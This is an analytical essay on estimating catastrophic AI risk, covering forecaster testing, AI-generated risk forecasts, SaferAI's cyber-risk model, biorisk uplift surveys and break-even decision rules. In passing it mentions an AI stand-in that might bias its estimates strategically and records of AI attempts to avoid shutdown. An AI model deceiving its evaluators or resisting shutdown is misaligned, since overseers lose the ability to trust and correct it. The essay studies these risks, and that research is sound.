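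Their conclusion is closer to true in practice than in arithmetic, because most people will never forecast anywhere near a thousand unlikely events. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions in total. The number of questions needed also grows as the lowest probability a forecaster will give falls. Detecting that someone never goes below one in 10,000 takes about 108,000 questions on events rarer than that. So a very long record could show that someone reports 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, but could hardly show that someone reports one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million. The questions must also be independent, and a thousand questions about the effects of one new AI system might amount to very few independent ones.

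The correction also doesn't answer their separate objection. They imagine a forecaster who predicts elections very accurately, then announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because the forecaster's record is about elections. A tester faces the same reference-class problem as the forecaster, because someone has to decide which past questions are similar enough to count. The thousand unlikely events would be things like coups in stable countries or failures of large banks, and a careful person can look up how often those happen. Someone could learn never to overestimate the chances of such events and still have no idea how likely AI is to kill everyone.

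Most of the evidence on how far the skill carries over is discouraging. The tournament's early results didn't favour either side on long-run risk, and superforecasters have done badly on AI progress, which is much closer to their usual questions than extinction is. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) adds that top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 at only 5%, a few months before it happened. He calls AI an anomaly, a field where techniques that work almost everywhere else seem to fail.

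### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its distant dates, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so they can be scored without waiting for the outcome. This can still encourage careful work, because a forecaster who can't talk to the others and expects them to work hard on the question has no better guess about their answers than the one she reaches by working hard on it herself.

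Researchers tried the method on real questions, including the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. They point out that the defence of the method depends on two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict each other.

Both assumptions are reasonable for Covid-19 policies, because forecasters who put in more effort could find case counts and the results of earlier restrictions. They are doubtful for extinction from AI. If there is little evidence to find, extra effort may only produce a more elaborate version of the forecaster's first opinion. Forecasters can also now predict each other easily by looking up the tournament's published medians and adjusting them slightly. The answers in a later tournament could then be closer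 together even if no one had learned anything about AI.

Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose ten forecasters all rely on a report with a misplaced decimal point, and each puts a risk at 3% when the evidence supports 0.3%. They predict one another perfectly and get the highest possible scores. A forecaster who notices the mistake but expects the others to miss it will still score best by predicting 3%. Under the Brier or logarithmic score, the mistake would eventually worsen all ten forecasters' scores.

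### Early questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to look for cruxes that will be settled soon. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers used the answers to write 75 questions precise enough to settle.

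Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think about extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is the size of the change of mind a forecaster should expect from learning the answer. It depends on how likely the event is as well as on how shocking it would be. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and a certain event, which is 10% likely, would raise that to 5.5%. For consistency, the estimate must fall to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen:

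10% × 5.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 1%

This question is useful because either answer noticeably changes the estimate. Asking about an event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening is nearly useless, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn nothing.

The researchers compared 13 interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

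One of the best interview questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election. One of the popular questions was about human-machine intelligence parity, the subject of the Metaculus forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor thought had little bearing on policy. The eight superforecasters seem to have agreed, because the parity question scored only 0.14% of the maximum possible value.

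Although nine times higher, the scores were still very low. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectually, scored 6.3% of the maximum, and only two of the 13 scored above 2%. The sample was also tiny, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the superforecasters answered these difficult questions very quickly. The experts, who were much more worried, preferred questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had managed to align their systems. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, so an event that would persuade one group might not persuade the other.

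The study also measured how much people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. The researchers suggest following up as the first questions come due in 2030. If a forecaster who expected to raise an estimate tenfold after some event then raises it by only 10%, that would show that the original conditional estimates meant little. Even a forecaster who updates as expected might be wrong about what the event implies.

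### Four AI models forecast catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a dashboard of AI-made forecasts that runs every week, in September 2026. The institute says each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

The first forecasts came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute asked these four models about the same kind of catastrophe it had asked its human panel about, and took the median of their forecasts.

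| AI-caused catastrophe | Median of four models | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two, so the other two estimates must both have been at least 4.5%, which puts Opus 5 at least three percentage points below the rest. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the 2050 figure fivefold, even when the question and the material the models read stay the same.

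The short-range figures depend on another assumption, that the danger is about to rise steeply. A risk of 0.01% over the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030 implies an average of about 0.14% a year after the first year, which is 14 times the first year's risk. Almost all of the 2030 figure therefore comes from the expected rise. That expectation may well be right, given how fast AI is improving, but the size of the predicted rise can't have come from counting past catastrophes.

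### What parity with superforecasters shows

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. ForecastBench combines "dataset" questions, drawn from regularly updated series such as share prices, with "market" questions, drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites that cover events of all kinds. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on market questions.

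"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. The superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although they normally succeed in large part by discussing and revising their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison gets less reliable with time.

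A newer contest avoids the outdated baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024. The best AI systems now seem to forecast ordinary events about as well as very good human forecasters.

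But some of that ability may come from other forecasters. Every system on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and every superforecaster, had access to a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score for repeating that price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
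| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, so most would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to showing they could beat it, and neither result was strong enough after correcting for the number of entries tested. The models in the first row had no search tools, so a modern system without the price would probably do much better than 51.5.

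No comparable market price exists for an AI catastrophe. People publish estimates of its probability, but unlike traders who misjudge an election, they have never lost money by being wrong. An AI model that forecasts well by slightly improving good human estimates will have only a poor one to start from.

The benchmark result also doesn't apply directly to the dashboard, because AIRO uses general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the systems that the Forecasting Research Institute named as reaching parity came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialized systems, which makes this difference less important.

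The kind of question matters more. AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. When each model assumed that AI progress over the next six months would be at the upper quartile of its own expectations, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Institute had found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The models have improved since, but the experts he spoke to still thought they were behind the best superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person.

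### New evidence or an echo

Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, found a more direct sign that AI models repeat what people have written. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models the first AI Impacts question, about extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0 to 70%.

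Surveys, experts or other forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the common answer is unlikely to be an independent judgement. The models learned from much of the same text, so close agreement among 241 of them may be much weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had thought separately. Telling the models to reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

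More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive. More capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, or they may reflect more of the writing by people who worry about it, and Kauk's data fit both explanations.

AIRO's models, unlike Kauk's, can look things up, so their estimates could reflect last week's security breach or a new safety test. They also don't simply copy the Institute's panel, since their figure for 2050 is three times as high. But a web search about AI catastrophe will find plenty of other human estimates, and 6% is well within their range. If experts chose 5% or 10% because it seemed a sensible number for an unlikely disaster, the models' figure may just repeat that guess.

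In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose two tests for AI estimates of quantities that nobody can observe. The estimator should be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that people can check, and its estimates should change sensibly when someone adds or removes evidence. They had one AI model play all the experts on a panel and predict how well various AI agents would do on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. With full information, the two leading models' predictions correlated with the true results at 0.91 or better. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation turned negative for two of the three sets, so the good predictions had come from real knowledge about the agents.

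AIRO's smaller harms could be the first test, because we will know within a few years whether some of them happened. Cybersecurity scores are much easier to predict than catastrophes, but even there, one of the largest errors came when the panel had to predict the score of an agent better than any it had seen. Lorenz and Fritz also tried the method on three earlier studies with human experts. Human and AI panels agreed on most quantities, but diverged most on open-ended counts and long-range forecasts, where every panel was least certain.

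For the second test, the Institute could run the dashboard twice, once as usual and once with every published estimate of AI risk blocked from the models' searches. If the 2050 figure changed a lot, that would show it depends heavily on people's earlier guesses. If it stayed at 6%, the models might still be drawing on guesses in their training data, so a full test would need a model trained without them, as Kauk suggests. The researchers could then give that model real evidence about AI systems, such as records of attempts to avoid shutdown, and check whether its estimate changed.

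## Checking a model that turns AI test results into expected harm

AI companies test their new systems for dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software, and the leading ones have promised extra precautions when a score passes some threshold. But a system that solves hacking puzzles does harm only if someone uses it against a target and gets past the defences, so a test score alone doesn't measure risk. In December 2025, researchers at the organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating harm from test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cybercrime.

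For one kind of attack, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. Experts judge that an AI system would raise each of these four factors by half. The expected harm then rises to about $253 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. Four moderate judgements can therefore produce a fivefold increase even if none of the experts believes AI would increase the harm that much.

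Carlsmith also multiplied a chain of judgements, but he was estimating the probability of a single event that has never happened. Cyberattacks happen often, so some of the factors in this model can come from records.

### From scenario to total

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios. They list types of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies), types of target and methods of attack, which give 560 combinations in their example. For the cyber study they chose nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, sabotage of critical infrastructure, and ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's files and demand payment. They favoured common attacks and dropped any where they expected AI to make little difference.

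Next they divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They multiply the chances of success for the steps an attack needs. Where either of two methods would do, they calculate the chance that at least one works.

The baseline is the level of risk without useful help from AI. Most of its figures come from reports two or three years old, from before criminals used AI widely. These reports have large gaps because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide breaches. There is also little information on how often each step of an attack succeeds. An expert therefore reviewed each baseline and suggested corrections. To test whether this kind of review catches mistakes, the modellers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered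 only one person, and an expert who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its figures.

The modellers use two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent the AI system's abilities. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, the modellers choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to estimate the factor if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve. Neither benchmark tests how well AI can deceive people, so experts have to guess its skill at writing a fraudulent email from its skill with code.

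Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers, taking all the values in each run from a single expert.

| Stage | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing scenarios | Past attacks and the modellers' opinion of what matters | Observed and stipulated |
| Baseline | Incident reports, with expert judgement in the gaps | Observed and elicited |
| Test score | The AI system's results | Observed |
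| Effect of the score on each factor | Experts' answers | Elicited |
| Safeguards and defences | Attackers can use the AI freely, and defenders don't adapt | Stipulated |
| Simulation | The formula and the shapes of the distributions | Stipulated |

The test score and parts of the baseline are measured, but experts estimate the connection between them. If they are wrong about what a high-scoring AI lets criminals do, more accurate scores won't correct the estimate of total harm.

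For the worst attacks, even the baseline lacks data. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a research centre's list of reports, includes a July 2026 report on catastrophic cyberattacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, causing about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Any estimate of its frequency based on past attacks therefore has to extrapolate from much smaller ones.

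### How uncertainty grows

Suppose experts give a 90% range for each of the four factors, and the top of each range is ten times the bottom. Multiplying the four tops together, and then the four bottoms, gives totals that differ by a factor of 10,000. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because the four factors are unlikely to all be near the top or all near the bottom.

The correct range is easy to calculate if each factor is log-normally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up too. Each range is one power of ten wide, so the range for the product is

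√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

powers of ten wide, a factor of 100. With n such factors, the range spans a factor of 10 to the power √n.

If the errors are correlated, the width changes. Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of any two factors. The width in powers of ten is then

√(4 + 12ρ)

| Correlation, ρ | 90% range of the product spans | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | a factor of 18 | 1.5 |
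| 0 | a factor of 100 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | a factor of about 1,450 | 12 |
| 1 | a factor of 10,000 | 50 |

The last column matters because expected harm is a mean. Correlation leaves the median of the product unchanged, but it makes all four factors more likely to be high together, and those rare cases dominate the mean. Someone who wrongly assumes independence when ρ is 0.5 will therefore underestimate expected harm by more than a factor of four and report too narrow a range.

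Most of the errors seem more likely to be positively correlated than negatively correlated. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Negative correlation is possible too. Criminals who use AI to send far more phishing emails may send worse ones, so attempts rise while the success rate falls. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, observe that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". Modelling the correlations takes a lot of work, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, and someone would have to guess the correlation for most of them.

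SaferAI's simulation deals with part of the problem. Unlike the simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, it takes every factor in a run from the same expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together. The experts also estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded. But the simulation doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect an easier crime to attract more criminals.

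The modellers also warn that the method probably understates harm when a few enormous losses make up much of the total. Experts asked for a typical loss and a plausible range tend to leave out attacks that cause a thousand times the usual loss, so the modellers recommend estimating such extremes separately.

### Nine experts and their AI stand-ins

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Because this scenario had ten factors and five test tasks for each, every expert had to give about 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The experts answered in two rounds, as in a Delphi study, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between.

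The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement over quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder, while disagreement over probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a quantity has no such limit. The experts also had less evidence for the hardest tasks, which represented AI systems that nobody had seen in use.

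A few answers suggest the work was too demanding. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, which they seem to have overlooked. Another gave the same figure for all five tasks, as though an AI system's skill made no difference.

Consulting human experts is expensive, so the modellers used AI for the other eight scenarios. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

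Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The stand-ins agreed with each other more than the humans did, but that may only be because one AI model was playing all five. They also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could solve all the easier ones too.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025. This is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the modellers had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The reason given in the stand-ins' answers was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the ranges in those answers were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail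 lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent fall came from the changed shape of the ranges.

The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. In the study, the best AI system of late 2025 could solve a little over half of Cybench, and the scale stopped near the top of the test. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported that two leading models were close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests also became too easy for these models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Once AI reaches the top of a scale, a much more dangerous system gets the same score as its predecessor, and so the same estimated risk.

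One reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the cyber model, suggested leaving out the benchmarks and asking experts directly how much yearly risk a particular AI system adds. Experts could then use everything they know about the system, but their estimates wouldn't show whether they disagree about the number of criminals or about the damage. Modellers could compare both kinds of estimate, as with Carlsmith's steps.

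### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, biosecurity experts have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that haven't happened.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to directly estimate the final probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had gained certain abilities.

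| Supposition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no separate figures.

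Under the safeguards, companies would keep their leading models' inner workings private and block attempts to get around the models' restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk, or almost 90%. This reduction is a judgement, like the risk itself, and part of it may be unrelated to AI, because screening would also stop attackers who had never used a chatbot.

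Someone who gives both the 0.3% and the 1.5% can think the virology condition is at most 20% likely. If its probability is p, the condition alone contributes p × 1.5% to the overall risk, and this contribution can't exceed 0.3%. The median participant did expect AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Some months after o3 had met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, the fivefold increase that the earlier experts had predicted. This was so even though the new survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The surveys had different panels, so perhaps nobody was inconsistent. The earlier experts may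 have assumed that an AI system with such a high score would also have other dangerous abilities, which o3 turned out to lack.

The later survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, including the three most important for reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI systems from the summer of 2025.

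| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. That is too few to show that AI was useless, and a rough 95% range for its effect runs from cutting the success rate by almost 80% to nearly tripling it. But a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, so the forecasters clearly overestimated what novices with AI could do.

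AI systems of about the same generation thus matched expert virologists on a test but gave novices no measurable help in a laboratory. The method depends on experts correctly judging how test scores translate into what people can do with AI's help, and here they judged badly. The danger may still be real, because AI has improved since, and someone with laboratory training might get more out of it than a novice.

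Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the estimate depends far more on who is asked than on the result of the trial. It is clearly assumption-driven by the earlier cut-offs. The range narrowed a lot in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result.

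### What practitioners say is missing

Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records. Nobody has done anything similar for models of catastrophic AI risk, and Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of checking one of the least developed parts of the field. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work, helped write their report, so some of this criticism comes from the method's own designers.

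It should be possible to check a model of AI cyber risk against losses from ordinary cybercrime. If the model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses barely change, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against it. In practice, the check is difficult because estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, and vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI was involved. It will also get harder as AI spreads, because fewer attacks without AI will remain to serve as a baseline.

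The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. A trial could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, and the modellers could compare the result with their experts' predictions. Active Site ran a trial like this for laboratory skills and found that the experts had predicted poorly. Participants also wanted modellers to list every assumption and its evidence, and to revisit the list when a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears.

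Participants also worried that using AI stand-ins for experts to estimate the danger from AI is circular, and that a more capable system might bias its answers strategically. Many still wanted to find out whether stand-ins work, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

They also warned that many current totals may be lower bounds, because any list of scenarios covers only part of the danger. That would be right if each scenario's estimate were accurate, but the cyber model assumes that attackers can use AI without restriction and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions push its estimates up. Readers therefore can't safely treat the total as a minimum or a maximum.

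### Totals, rankings and safeguards

An estimate of total expected harm is right only if every factor is right or the errors happen to cancel. A comparison within one scenario depends much less on getting every factor right, because many errors affect both sides equally. If a safeguard would cut the chance of a successful attack by 60% without changing the other factors, it would cut expected harm by 60%, whether that harm is $10 million a year or $1 billion. If another safeguard costs the same but would cut the number of attempts by 30%, the first is the better choice however large the total harm is.

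The 60% and the 30% are still judgements, and the virologists' forecasts show how wrong such judgements can be. But these are only two numbers, and researchers can test them, for instance by measuring how often people get past a safeguard. The method therefore best supports conclusions about safeguards and weak points in an attack.

Errors cancel less often when a modeller ranks different scenarios, because the attackers and the typical damage differ between them. Suppose the estimated total harm for each of two scenarios has a 90% range spanning a factor of 100, and the errors are independent. If one scenario's median is ten times the other's, it has about an 88% chance of being the more harmful. If its median is only three times as high, the chance is 71%. A ranking is therefore useful mainly when the gaps between scenarios are large.

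Murray and colleagues make a similar recommendation for the cyber study. They advise against basing decisions on its exact figures but think it can help to set priorities. Jackson and colleagues add that two models with very different totals may still rank the same three measures in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more for a decision than accurate totals. Agreement is good evidence only if the models have different foundations, since two models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts may agree because they share a mistake.

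A regulator that wants to cap the expected damage from an AI system has to use an estimate of the total. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may require conservative assumptions and an estimate from the upper end of the range. If the high estimate for each of the four factors is ten times the low one, the upper end of the total is ten times the median when the errors are independent and 100 times the median when they are perfectly correlated.

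## Choosing a measure when the probability is unreliable

People can often decide whether to take a precaution without knowing the probability of the disaster. They only need to know whether it lies above or below the break-even probability, at which the precaution is just worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and cuts the annual risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage by a tenth. It breaks even at an annual risk of 1%. If it cost $100 million a year, it would break even at 0.01%.

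Suppose that reasonable estimates of the annual risk run from 0.1% to 5%. That whole range is above the cheap measure's break-even point of 0.01%, so everyone who accepts the range should want the measure, whatever exact number they favor. If the measure cost $60 billion, it would break even at 6%, and they should all reject it. The exact number matters only when the break-even point falls inside the range, as it does at $10 billion. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, similarly finds break-even analysis most useful when an agency can identify a lower or upper bound.

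The range still has to be believable. Someone who puts the annual risk at one in a million would reject even the cheap measure, because it would cost $100 million to prevent $1 million of expected damage. The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. If spread evenly, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, and a 2% risk by 2050 is less than 0.1% a year.

Analysts can use the same method to solve for other missing inputs. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, defines break-even analysis as finding the smallest value of the unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. Sunstein describes a rule on rear visibility in cars that the US government defended partly by citing benefits it couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. An analyst who can't price that benefit can still work out how much it would have to be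 worth for the rule's benefits to cover its costs.

The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. If the spending removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth $50 per person a year, or about 0.05% of GDP.

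Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This is evidence of how much a country will give up when people are visibly dying, but it doesn't show that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

The break-even point can itself depend heavily on assumptions. In slides from November 2025, Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth from AI. The answer is 33% under one standard assumption about how much people value extra consumption, but 2% or less if that value falls faster as people get richer. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people in the model would accept a risk of about 25%.

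### Worst cases and regrets

When the break-even point lies inside the range, someone who won't settle on a single probability needs another way to choose. The table gives expected losses, including the measure's cost, for the $10 billion measure in billions of dollars a year.

| | Annual risk of 0.1% | Annual risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 10 | 500 |
| With the measure | 19 | 460 |

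One rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This favours the measure, because that loss is $460 billion with it and $500 billion without it. The rule has to use expected losses because the measure only reduces the chance of the disaster, not the damage it does. If the disaster happened anyway, the measure would have added $10 billion to a $10 trillion loss, so a comparison of only the worst outcomes would favour rejecting it.

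Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best one available at each probability. Buying the measure loses $9 billion more than necessary if the risk is 0.1%, while not buying it loses $40 billion more than necessary if the risk is 5%. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum excess loss, so it also favours the measure.

But suppose the upper end of the range is 1.5% instead of 5%. The expected loss there is $150 billion without the measure and $145 billion with it, so buying is still better under the worst-case rule. But the maximum regret is now only $5 billion from not buying, compared with $9 billion from buying, so not buying is now better under minimax regret, even though the measure's cost and effectiveness haven't changed.

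The measure's expected net benefit explains why. At an annual risk of p, in billions of dollars, it is

1,000p − 10

The worst-case rule therefore favours buying whenever the upper end of the range is above 1%, regardless of the lower end. Minimax regret favours buying whenever their average is above 1%. That average is 2.55% for the first range and 0.8% for the second. The choice switches when the upper end is 1.9%.

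With two options like these, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as the probability. Someone who thinks in ratios might prefer the geometric mean of 0.1% and 5%, about 0.7%, and would reject the measure even with the wider range.

The ends of the range are therefore assumptions too, and they may come from very few people. The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers had a median of about 3%, but the midpoint of their range is about 39%, so the highest estimate alone would determine almost the whole result.

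Minimax regret also depends on which options are compared. With the earlier range of 0.1% to 1.5%, for example, the options could also include a larger programme that costs $40 billion a year and removes half the risk.

| | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 1.5% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| $10 billion measure | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| $40 billion programme | 35 | 0 | 35 |

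The rule now selects the $10 billion measure, although it selected doing nothing when those were the only two options. An official who wanted that measure could get it selected by adding a more expensive proposal that nobody intends to adopt.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method that relies less on the ends of a single range. They came to prefer policies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when one of them was working on climate change, the other on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, and their colleague Steve Bankes on how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about future wars.

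In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and run it through a model thousands of times with different assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, then change the policy to avoid them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this as using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty, not better predictions.

Suppose analysts are unsure of both the annual risk and the effectiveness of the $10 billion measure, which they think removes between 2% and 20% of the risk. It is worth its cost only if the annual risk multiplied by the share removed is more than 0.1%.

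| Share of risk removed | Annual risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

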